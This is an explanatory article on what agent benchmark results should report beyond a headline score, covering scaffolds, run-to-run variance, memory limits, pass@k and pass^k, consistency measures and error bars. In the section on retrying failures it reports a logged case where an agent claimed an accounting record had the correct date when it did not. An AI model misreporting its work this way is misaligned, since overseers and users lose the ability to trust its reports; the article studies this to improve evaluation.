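# What LLM agent benchmark results should report beyond the final score

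## What an agent benchmark score is and how it is produced

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) combined with software that lets it act over many steps. It can open files, run commands or query a database, then use the result to choose its next action. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a way of checking each attempt. Some benchmarks consist of bug reports from real software projects. Others simulate a customer who wants to change a flight, or require the agent to operate a web browser or a desktop computer. Researchers and AI companies run an agent on the tasks and publish the percentage it solved. This percentage is the headline score, the figure people quote and often the only one they see.

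### The parts of an evaluation

The scaffold is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools and the control loop that feeds each result back to the model. "Agent" means the model and scaffold together, so *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) treats every model-scaffold pair as a separate agent. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4's results on one set of software tasks ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that relied on document retrieval to 28.3% with a scaffold named CodeR. A score quoted with only the model's name leaves out the scaffold, which in this case changed the result tenfold.

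The harness is a separate program that starts the tasks, runs the agent, records what happens and calls the grader. The grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a set of software tests, a rule that compares the answer with a stored one, or another language model (an LLM judge). A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one task, from first prompt to grading. A run is one pass through all the tasks of a benchmark, with one rollout per task. The log is the stored record of a rollout's messages, tool calls, environment responses, errors and grade.

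These terms vary between sources. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a rollout, "transcript" for a log and "agent harness" for a scaffold. The last term is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness. Academic papers often use "trajectory", and many use "run" for both a single attempt and a whole pass.

### One task, from prompt to percentage

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the creators of the original SWE-bench. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. For a while, nearly every new model announcement included a SWE-bench Verified score. The benchmark is no longer a good measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the tasks models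 still failed had tests that reject correct solutions, and that the models had seen some of the answers in training. It is still a good worked example because the way it runs and scores agents is typical of agent benchmarks and unusually well documented.

One example task, django-9296, concerns the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. The class splits a long list of items into pages. In *Paginator just implement the __iter__ function*, a ticket on Django's bug tracker, mlhamel pointed out that programmers had to use `page_range` to go through all the pages. mlhamel asked for an `__iter__` method, which would let an ordinary Python loop run over the object directly, and included three lines of code to implement it.

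The harness first starts a container, an isolated software environment with Django's code from before the fix. The scaffold then builds the prompt from the issue text and some instructions. Evaluators make many choices at this stage. *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark page by the research group Epoch AI, describes a setup in which the prompt lists the available tools and the budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and includes a warning not to modify the tests. The container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history so that the agent cannot look up the human fix. A bare percentage doesn't show any of these choices, yet when Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and re-evaluated key models, their performance improved significantly on what was nominally the same benchmark.

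Next comes the loop. At every step the model receives the conversation so far and generates a response, usually some reasoning and a tool call. The environment executes the call and returns its output, which joins the conversation. Bjarnason and colleagues treat the whole rollout as one long sequence, its pieces joined end to end in the order they occurred:

$$\tau = (C_1, G_1, R_1, \ldots, G_K, R_K)$$

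Here $C_1$ is the initial prompt, $G_k$ is what the model generates at step $k$, $R_k$ is the environment's response and $K$ is the number of steps. The loop stops when the model submits its work or hits a limit on steps, time or money.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared two rollouts of the Paginator task by the same agent, which ran the mid-sized model Qwen3-32B in a minimal scaffold of their own. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the wording of the model's reasoning differed slightly, and so did the first tool call. In one rollout, the agent assumed a file path and searched that file. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the Python syntax. In the other, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and put the method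 in the right place. Complete logs record all of these steps, including where the two rollouts diverged.

Only a patch leaves the loop for grading. A patch is text that lists the lines to add and remove. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a submission for one task has three fields: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. It has no field for the number of steps, the tokens, the cost or the scaffold. The record of searches and dead ends is also lost unless someone has kept the log separately.

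The harness then applies the patch to the project and runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the human fix, and are there to catch damage to unrelated parts of the program. An attempt counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The misplaced method in the Paginator task therefore scores zero, the same as if the agent had never found the file. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. The score also doesn't show how an agent achieved a pass.

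Some newer benchmarks grade more finely than pass or fail. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) scores 100 expert-written software tasks on weighted criteria that give partial credit. This distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt better than pass-or-fail grading does, but it still grades only the result and not the steps the agent took to reach it.

Some rollouts are never properly tested, for example because the patch is empty or does not apply to the code, the container fails to start, or grading times out. SWE-bench's harness keeps separate counts of empty patches, errors, likely infrastructure failures, and failures that either the environment or the patch could have caused. It also saves the full test output for each task. At this stage, an evaluator still has a fair amount of information about what went wrong.

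Then comes the average. If an agent attempts each of $N$ tasks once, the headline score is

$$r = \frac{\text{number of tasks solved}}{N}$$

With 500 tasks, each solved task adds 0.2 percentage points to the score. The share of tasks solved estimates pass@1, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The related metrics pass@k and pass^k cover several attempts at each task. The average doesn't show which tasks the agent solved. Two agents that both score 60% have each solved 300 tasks, but may have as few as 100 of them in common. The number of tasks, $N$, can also differ between scores on the same benchmark. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, and it notes that the published score for GPT-5 used 477 tasks and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 489.

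The scoring rule is the full procedure that turns a set of rollouts into a headline score, including any exclusions. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) calls it the "reporting rule" and points out that each stage can drop information that readers cannot recover from the score. If the evaluator has kept the logs, someone can recover that information from them. Otherwise, someone has to rerun the rollouts, and by then the model or the tools may have changed.

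### Why a multiple-choice test loses less

Evaluators of language models got used to reporting single scores on tests much simpler than agent benchmarks. In a multiple-choice test, the model reads a question and produces a letter, which the grader compares with a key. If the evaluator publishes the model's answers, readers know most of what happened in each attempt, though this is somewhat less true for models that reason at length before answering. Nothing needs to be installed, and an early mistake can affect few later steps.

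An agent's attempts can vary widely in length. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, on SWE-bench Verified, one successful attempt took 12 steps. The model looked over the repository, wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, ran it, edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted a fix that passed the tests. Many other successful attempts took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens, but each success added the same amount to the score.

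The spread persists with better models. Pigott ran seven frontier models five times each and found that the median number of steps per rollout ranged from 33 to 166 depending on the model, with little relation to score. Steps are a rough proxy for cost, since one step can be a brief command and another can involve long reasoning. Still, such a wide range with so little relation to score means that readers cannot infer an agent's effort from its rank.

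An agent can also score zero on a task because the environment failed, a problem that hardly arises with a list of questions. When Anthropic inspected failed tasks, it found that in some cases the model had behaved correctly but the environment was badly set up, or the harness had applied an installation patch twice. OpenAI gave unreliable environments, which could make valid solutions fail, as one of three reasons for overhauling the original SWE-bench.

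### What rests on the score, and what critics want beside it

People use these percentages to make decisions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) observes that AI companies promote new models with coding scores and that other companies use the same scores to choose which tools to buy. Kirgis and colleagues add decisions about release and funding. A reported gain of three points may be enough to lead a research team to pursue a particular line of work. Scores are also used in safety assessments. In 2024, OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for judging whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking severe dangers. In such an assessment, a score that is too low can do as much harm as one that is too high, because it makes a capable model look safe.

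Critics want benchmark results to include error analysis, run-level variance and efficiency measures. Error analysis means reading the logs to find out why rollouts failed and whether the successes were real. Run-level variance is how much the headline score differs between runs of the same agent under the same settings, and readers need it to judge whether a lead would hold if the runs were repeated. Efficiency measures are the tokens, money, tool calls and time used per task. Kirgis and colleagues argue for the logs and Bjarnason and colleagues for repeated runs, while Anthropic's guide includes tracking turns, tool calls, tokens and delays alongside the grade. Ganhotra's rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", is aimed more at the benchmark itself, and the trail should include checks for leaked answers and for requirements that the tests assume but the task never states.

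None of this is an argument for dropping the headline score. Bjarnason and colleagues still recommend reporting pass@1, but estimated from several runs, and they calculate that a single run of each agent can reliably reveal a gap as large as ten points. Kirgis and colleagues grant that outcome-only grading is simple and easy to scale, and they do not claim that reading logs is sufficient either. They object when people infer from a high score that an agent is capable, and from its capability that it will be useful in real work and safe to deploy.

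An agent benchmark score is of interest mainly as a forecast of how the agent will do on other people's code. The benchmark task itself is rarely a job that someone needs done; the Paginator class, for example, has already been repaired. If the task were the real job, it would be fair to judge the agent only by whether it fixed the bug, even if it did so by an unexpected route. But when a lucky search or a broken container helped the agent pass, the same help may not be available on other code.

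## How much results change when the same agent is run again

A lucky search can decide whether an agent solves a task. The simplest way to see how much luck affects a score is to run the same agent again with the same settings. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the two scores typically differ by one or two percentage points, about the size of many improvements that researchers announce. The difference can be much larger on benchmarks with fewer tasks.

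### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation between runs comes from the model. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a chatbot's answer, a different pick often changes only the wording, but in an agent it can also change the next tool call. The agent then sees a different result, which affects everything it does afterwards.

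Results can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which a chip adds up a long list of numbers slightly affects the total. That order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. Users of commercial models cannot control the server's load, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models either.

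Tools and timing also make results vary between runs. Websites change, and a service that answered yesterday may time out today. Many benchmarks limit how long an agent may take, so a slow reply from the model's server can turn a success into a failure. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) therefore reports which speed tier of the model provider's service its time-limited experiments used, but it does not measure how much the tier mattered. Sahu and Pandey (2026) describe an extreme case in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*. Their server reloaded the model before every rollout, and with identical settings an agent succeeded five times out of five and then zero times out of five. The results became stable once they kept the model loaded.

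In some benchmarks, the agent interacts with a second model. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, a language model plays the customer. It may give a booking number unprompted in one run and only when asked in another. Repeated runs therefore measure the combined variation of both models.

Graders vary too. An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same work, and Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, replaced one with the true grades in their experiments because its verdicts were too noisy. Software tests can also pass on one occasion and fail on the next, especially when they time a program. An agent asked to speed up a web service may get credit for a small gain that is only measurement error. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), the evaluators timed each starting system three times, averaged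 the results and used those fixed baselines for all 1,755 rollouts. This makes the agents comparable, but any error left in a baseline affects every rollout on that task in the same direction, and repeating the rollouts won't reveal it.

### What memory limits do to a score

A machine's resource limits can affect scores as much as the model's randomness does. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as compiling software, recommended memory and processor capacity for each task. When Anthropic ran it, the scores did not match the official leaderboard. Segato (2026), in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, traced the mismatch to how the two systems enforced the recommended memory. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

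Segato then kept the model, harness and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Between the strict limit and three times the recommendation, scores changed no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40), because most of the rollouts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommendation and no limit, scores rose by almost 4 points. Infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, so fewer crashes cannot explain the whole gain. The agents were also solving tasks with methods that needed more memory than the tighter limits allowed. From the strict limit to no limit, the score rose by 6 points in total (p < 0.01).

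One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some language models start by installing a large set of data science packages, and the container crashes during installation if it has too little memory. A language model that writes the mathematics from scratch passes regardless of the memory limit. The limit therefore affects how the language models rank as well as their scores.

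The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Segato ran 227 problems ten times each and found that scores rose by 1.54 points with five times the baseline memory. All of these experiments used Anthropic's models, so the size of the effect for other companies' models is uncertain.

Under a memory limit, a brief spike in memory use may end one rollout but not the next, which adds to run-level variance. A generous limit raises the score of every run on that machine, so averaging over runs doesn't remove the advantage. Anyone comparing scores from two laboratories needs to know the memory limits each one used. Segato recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

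Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted this approach. For version 4.0, released in 2026, they ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that do not affect the final scores. They also gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the best models rarely or never reach, and repaired 19 tasks, some because the grader was unreliable. They changed the main version number to signal that old scores are not comparable with new ones. Other evaluators deliberately keep the machine's limits in the test. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, counts rollouts in which the agent ran out of memory. That is reasonable where careful use of memory is part of the job, but the memory limit (between 4 and 32 GiB, depending on the task) should then be reported with the score. Its main results also use only one rollout per agent and task, so readers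 cannot tell how much the scores would change if the agents were run again.

### Sixty thousand rollouts on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs of the same agent. They used three models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. Nano-agent is the minimal scaffold from the Paginator example, and none of the models could have seen it in training. R2E-Gym has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train that model. The team tested each model and scaffold pair at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at zero, which gave 12 configurations. Running each configuration ten times on 500 tasks produced 60,000 rollouts, with 1.88 million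 tool calls and more than 25 billion tokens.

The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over ten runs, in percent. The standard deviation measures how far a single run's score typically is from the mean.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
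| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 31.6% to 37.0%. A team that ran it once could honestly have published either figure, and if they then made a useless change to the prompt and ran it again, they might have announced an improvement of several points.

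These ranges are easy to misuse because the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 1.1 standard deviations for two runs, 1.7 for three, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten. A gap of 4 points among three runs therefore suggests more variation than a gap of 6 points among ten. The standard deviation does not grow in this way, so it is the figure to compare between studies. In these experiments it was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

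None of the six pairs varied less at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature, and four varied more. The increases may be chance, since ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, but there is no sign of a large drop in variation. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero for reproducibility may therefore measure a weaker agent and still get different scores from run to run.

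Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the point where two rollouts of the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd. The first difference always fell within the first 1% of the rollout. A difference in wording may appear well before it affects the result, and many such differences are presumably harmless, unlike the one in the Paginator task.

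Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference between runs can affect more later steps. That is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. Their scaffolds also keep the whole conversation in context. Many agents in everyday use instead summarise earlier steps to save space, and the summaries could add variation.

The choice of scaffold can affect these scores far more than randomness does. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Variation between runs matters when someone draws a conclusion from a difference of two or three percentage points.

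### pass@k and pass^k

The standard deviation of a headline score describes the benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the agent is dependable on any particular task. Two other measures show this, and both require several rollouts per task.

Suppose an evaluator makes $m$ attempts at each of $N$ tasks, and the agent succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed, both averaged over tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as follows:

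$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{N\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{m-c_i}{k}$$

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{c_i}{k}$$

There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ attempts from the $m$ on record. For task $i$, $\binom{m-c_i}{k}$ of those choices contain only failures and $\binom{c_i}{k}$ contain only successes. Dividing by $\binom{m}{k}$ turns these counts into shares, and dividing the sum by $N$ averages the shares over tasks. Subtracting the average all-failure share from one gives the average share of choices with at least one success. With $k=1$, both formulas give the average success rate, pass@1.

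Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks ten times. Agent A solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four. Agent B solves every task in six of its ten attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 60%.

| | pass@1 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 2.4% | 100% |

Agent B succeeds on six of its ten attempts at each task. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, only 6 consist entirely of successes, so the chance that all five succeed is 2.4%. Only four attempts failed, so any five include at least one success and pass@5 is 100%. Agent A gets the same result each time it tries a task, so its figures stay at 60%.

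Agent B's pass^5 differs from 0.6^5, or 7.8%, because the example gives it the same number of successes on every task. If Agent B had a 60% chance of success on each attempt, it would by chance succeed nine or ten times on some tasks and three or four times on others. The lucky tasks would raise the average pass^5, and over many repetitions of the experiment the estimate would average 7.8%.

The example also shows why a steady headline score can come from an unsteady agent. If agent $i$'s attempts are independent and $p_i$ is its chance of solving task $i$, the standard deviation of the score from one run to the next is

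$$\sigma_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The standard deviation of the score across runs is zero for Agent A and about 15 points for Agent B, which has a 60% chance of passing each of ten tasks. With 500 tasks of the same kind, Agent B's standard deviation would be 2.2 points, because good and bad luck on different tasks mostly cancels out in the average. The agent would be no more dependable on any one task.

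Real agents fall between A and B. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run on average (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), even though its score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Pass@5 is the relevant figure for a user who needs one success in five tries, and pass^5 for a user who needs the agent to work every time. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The largest gain from retrying was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

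Longer tasks show a similar pattern. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in real business software, most of which take more than 100 steps, and gave partial credit for each requirement met. When four models tried each task three times and only the best result counted, the average score rose by roughly 8 points. The paper calls this best-of-three score pass@3, but it is an average of partial scores, so it is not directly comparable with the pass@k above. Some models gained much more than others, which suggests that the models differ in how often they fail at work they are able to do.

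Shi and colleagues also report how many tasks each model completed in full. The highest count was four of 106 tasks (3.8%), and several models completed two. Running the benchmark again could easily change how these models rank.

### Consistency against accuracy in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, which they cut to 26 tasks because the rest had known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

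Their measure of outcome consistency uses $\hat{p}_t$, the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded, averaged over $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

With five attempts, a task contributes 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Agent A from the example above would score 1 and Agent B would score 0.04. An agent that fails every attempt also scores 1, so outcome consistency is hard to interpret without accuracy. In the table on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that solves 50.3% has an outcome consistency of 0.55.

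This formula corrects a mistake that four readers independently found in an earlier version of the paper. That version calculated the sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a larger population from a small sample, and divided it by the largest variance possible at the task's success rate. For pass-or-fail results, this ratio was above 1 whenever some of a task's attempts passed and others failed. The score then became negative, and the software set it to zero. A task with four successes out of five therefore got the same score as one with an even split.

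Resource consistency measures whether an agent uses similar amounts of money, time and API calls when it repeats a task:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the set of resources, and $\sigma_r$ and $\mu_r$ are the standard deviation and mean of resource $r$ over the attempts. Rabanser and colleagues use only successful attempts, so that failures that end early aren't mistaken for efficient successes. An agent that always uses the same amounts scores 1, and one whose standard deviation is 30% of the mean for every resource scores 0.74. The agents on the tracker score between 0.68 and 0.81, which corresponds to standard deviations of very roughly 20% to 40% of the mean. Usage varied most on GAIA, and for most models it became less predictable on harder questions.

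Rabanser and colleagues average three properties into an overall reliability score: consistency, robustness (how well the agent copes with faulty tools and reworded instructions), and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its results). Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Across attempts, agents tended to use the same kinds of actions but in a different order.

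The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues built the score. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so the average has little room to rise. The tracker's figures for outcome consistency alone look somewhat better for recent models. The four agents with accuracy above 74% score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the six with accuracy between 44% and 63% score between 0.55 and 0.73. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because an agent that solves 80% of tasks on average cannot score below 0.36, while one that solves 50% can score zero.

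The final version of the paper added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, with small gains in reliability on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker still had no newer models in late November 2026, so we don't know whether the latest ones have improved. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, and a different one might change the results.

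### Claims that did not survive a repeat

Sahu and Pandey retracted two of their own results after repeating them. They were training a computer-use agent, which works from screenshots and operates websites by clicking and typing. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent wrongly treated the filter for remote jobs as already on, so it never clicked the button. In an earlier draft, they reported that training had failed to correct this error, with 0 successes out of 14 over four attempts, and concluded that training could not correct it.

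Sahu and Pandey then trained the agent five times with different random seeds. They tested each version on 21 new screens where the right action was to fix the mistake. The five versions did so on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screens, an average of 53%, so the original zero came from an unlucky seed. They also retracted a graph showing success rising steadily from 47% to 82% as the number of training examples grew from 4 to 16. Averaged over three repeats with different data, success was 44%, 25% and 40%, with no steady rise.

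The variation here came from training, since testing the same trained version again on the same screens gave the same result each time. This doesn't conflict with what Bjarnason and colleagues found, because each test asked for a single action on a fixed screen and small differences couldn't build up over a long rollout. Repeating only the evaluation would have confirmed the wrong conclusion, so a claim about a training method needs repeated training runs.

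A mean and standard deviation would also have described these results badly. When Sahu and Pandey extended the experiment to ten training runs, the results seemed to fall into two clusters, one around 9% and the other around 80%, with few runs near the average. The evidence for two clusters is suggestive (p = 0.07). With so few runs, it is easy to report every result. Sahu and Pandey also calculated that, with this much variation, a true improvement of 7.7 points would look like a decline in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons. That estimate applies to experiments as noisy as their hardest one, and most benchmark comparisons are probably less noisy.

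Ye and colleagues at Salesforce repeated other researchers' experiments on agents that write notes after each task and consult them later, which should make the agents improve as they go. One such method, ReasoningBank, had raised an agent's score from 46.7% to 53.9% in its developers' tests on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. When Ye and colleagues ran it three times with a newer model, the score rose by 1.5 points, from 54.8% to 56.3%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

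Shuffling the tasks reversed the result, and agents with memory scored 4.5 points below the agent without it. Real users don't sort their requests by difficulty, but WebArena's default order happens to start with easier tasks, which gives an agent a chance to collect useful notes before the hard ones.

This is weaker evidence against the original result than it may appear. The newer model was already better without memory than the older one was with it, so it may have had less to learn. Three runs are also too few to rule out a real gain of a point or two. But the experiments undermine the general claim that this kind of memory makes agents better, because the benefit disappeared when the tasks were given in another order that is at least as realistic.

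Memory also seemed to make the agents' scores vary more between runs. The standard deviation rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, presumably because an agent that gets lucky early writes different notes and carries them into later tasks. Even without memory, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points on a set of 180 tasks and by 6.7 points, or three tasks, on a set of 45. Ye and colleagues calculate the standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs, whereas the usual formula for a sample divides by one less. With three runs, this makes their figures about 18% smaller, so anyone comparing them with another study should check which formula it used.

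### If failures can be caught and retried

Consistency may matter little if software can detect a failed attempt and retry, because the user sees only the success. In that case, pass@k is the figure that matters, and Agent B is much better than Agent A. Agent A will never solve four of its ten tasks, while Agent B needs fewer than two attempts per task on average.

The argument holds for some kinds of work. A patch that breaks Python's syntax, as in the Paginator task, fails as soon as someone runs the file, and replacing it takes only the time and tokens of another attempt. But pass@k relies on something to pick out the successful attempt without error. On a benchmark, the hidden tests do this. A developer with a new bug has only the existing tests and any the agent writes.

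An imperfect check does the most harm on tasks that the agent cannot solve. Suppose the check wrongly accepts one failed attempt in ten. An agent that is allowed five tries at a task it cannot solve then has a 41% chance of submitting a wrong answer as correct. Retrying would therefore help Agent B a great deal, but it would turn some of Agent A's visible failures into hidden ones.

Agents are not good at checking their own work. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task, then calculated how often a successful attempt had a higher rating than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5. On the tracker, the figures range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the agent with the highest task accuracy has 0.54. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but that does little to help software decide whether to retry a particular task.

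Shi and colleagues describe such a failure in a log. Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a bill dated 20 March in an accounting program. At step 124 it noticed that the date was 19 March and tried to correct it, but it never checked whether the correction had worked. It then reported that the bill had the right date, although the record still had the wrong one. A retry system that relied on the agent's report would have accepted the work.

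A separate model may do better. Sahu and Pandey showed 16 screens to four models and asked whether the task was complete. None of the models accepted any of the 14 screens with unfinished work as complete. The other two screens showed finished work, and the weakest model recognised neither. The lack of false acceptances is encouraging, but 16 screens are too few to estimate an error rate.

Some failures also can't be undone. In the τ-bench experiments, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The customer may already have the money by the time a mistaken refund is discovered. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents whose work a person reviews, such as coding assistants, and agents that act alone. An inconsistent suggestion is a nuisance to a reviewer, but an agent that acts alone may approve one customer's request and refuse an identical one from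 the next. They also accept that variety can be useful, for instance in brainstorming.

pass@k is more useful when checks are reliable and mistakes are reversible, while pass^k is more useful when an agent has to be right every time. A pass@k score should appear with the cost of the extra attempts. Benchmark publishers rarely know which situation their readers are in, but they can calculate both figures from the same repeated runs.

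## Error bars and the number of runs a comparison needs

An error bar shows how far a score is likely to be from the value it estimates. Readers usually care about more than the tasks in the benchmark, so the error bar should reflect how much the score would change with a different set of tasks, as well as the spread between runs. The spread between runs is enough if readers care only about the benchmark's own tasks.

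*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted textbook statistics to this problem. It treats the benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a huge, unseen collection of similar tasks. Other researchers have since corrected parts of the method and applied it to agents, but the basic calculation is the same.

### Luck with the tasks and luck on the tasks

Suppose an agent attempts each of $N$ tasks $K$ times and solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt. Its average result on a task depends on the task's difficulty and on chance. Let $B$ be the variance of $p_i$ across tasks, which measures how much difficulty varies. A single pass-or-fail attempt at task $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and averaging $K$ independent attempts divides that by $K$. Let $W$ be the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all tasks.

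The two variances add up, so a task's average result has a variance of $B + W/K$. Averaging over $N$ independent tasks divides this by $N$, and the square root is the standard error of the headline score:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{N}}$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This standard deviation equals $\sqrt{W/N}$, so $W$ is $500 \times 0.015^2$, or about 0.11. For pass-or-fail results, $B$ and $W$ add up to the mean times one minus the mean, which is $0.344 \times 0.656$, or about 0.23. That leaves about 0.11 for $B$ as well. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

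| Runs | For similar tasks in general | For these 500 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 1.5 | 0 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. After one run, that is 4.2 points each way when the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks in general. Five runs reduce this to 3.2 points, and more runs cannot reduce it below 2.9.

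The standard deviation of a few headline scores is a poor estimate of $W$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variance between attempts at each task and averaging over tasks. In a simulated benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of the estimate from headline scores. The method assumes that random variation on each task is independent of variation on the others. If a slow server affects a whole run, that assumption fails, and only a comparison between runs will show the effect.

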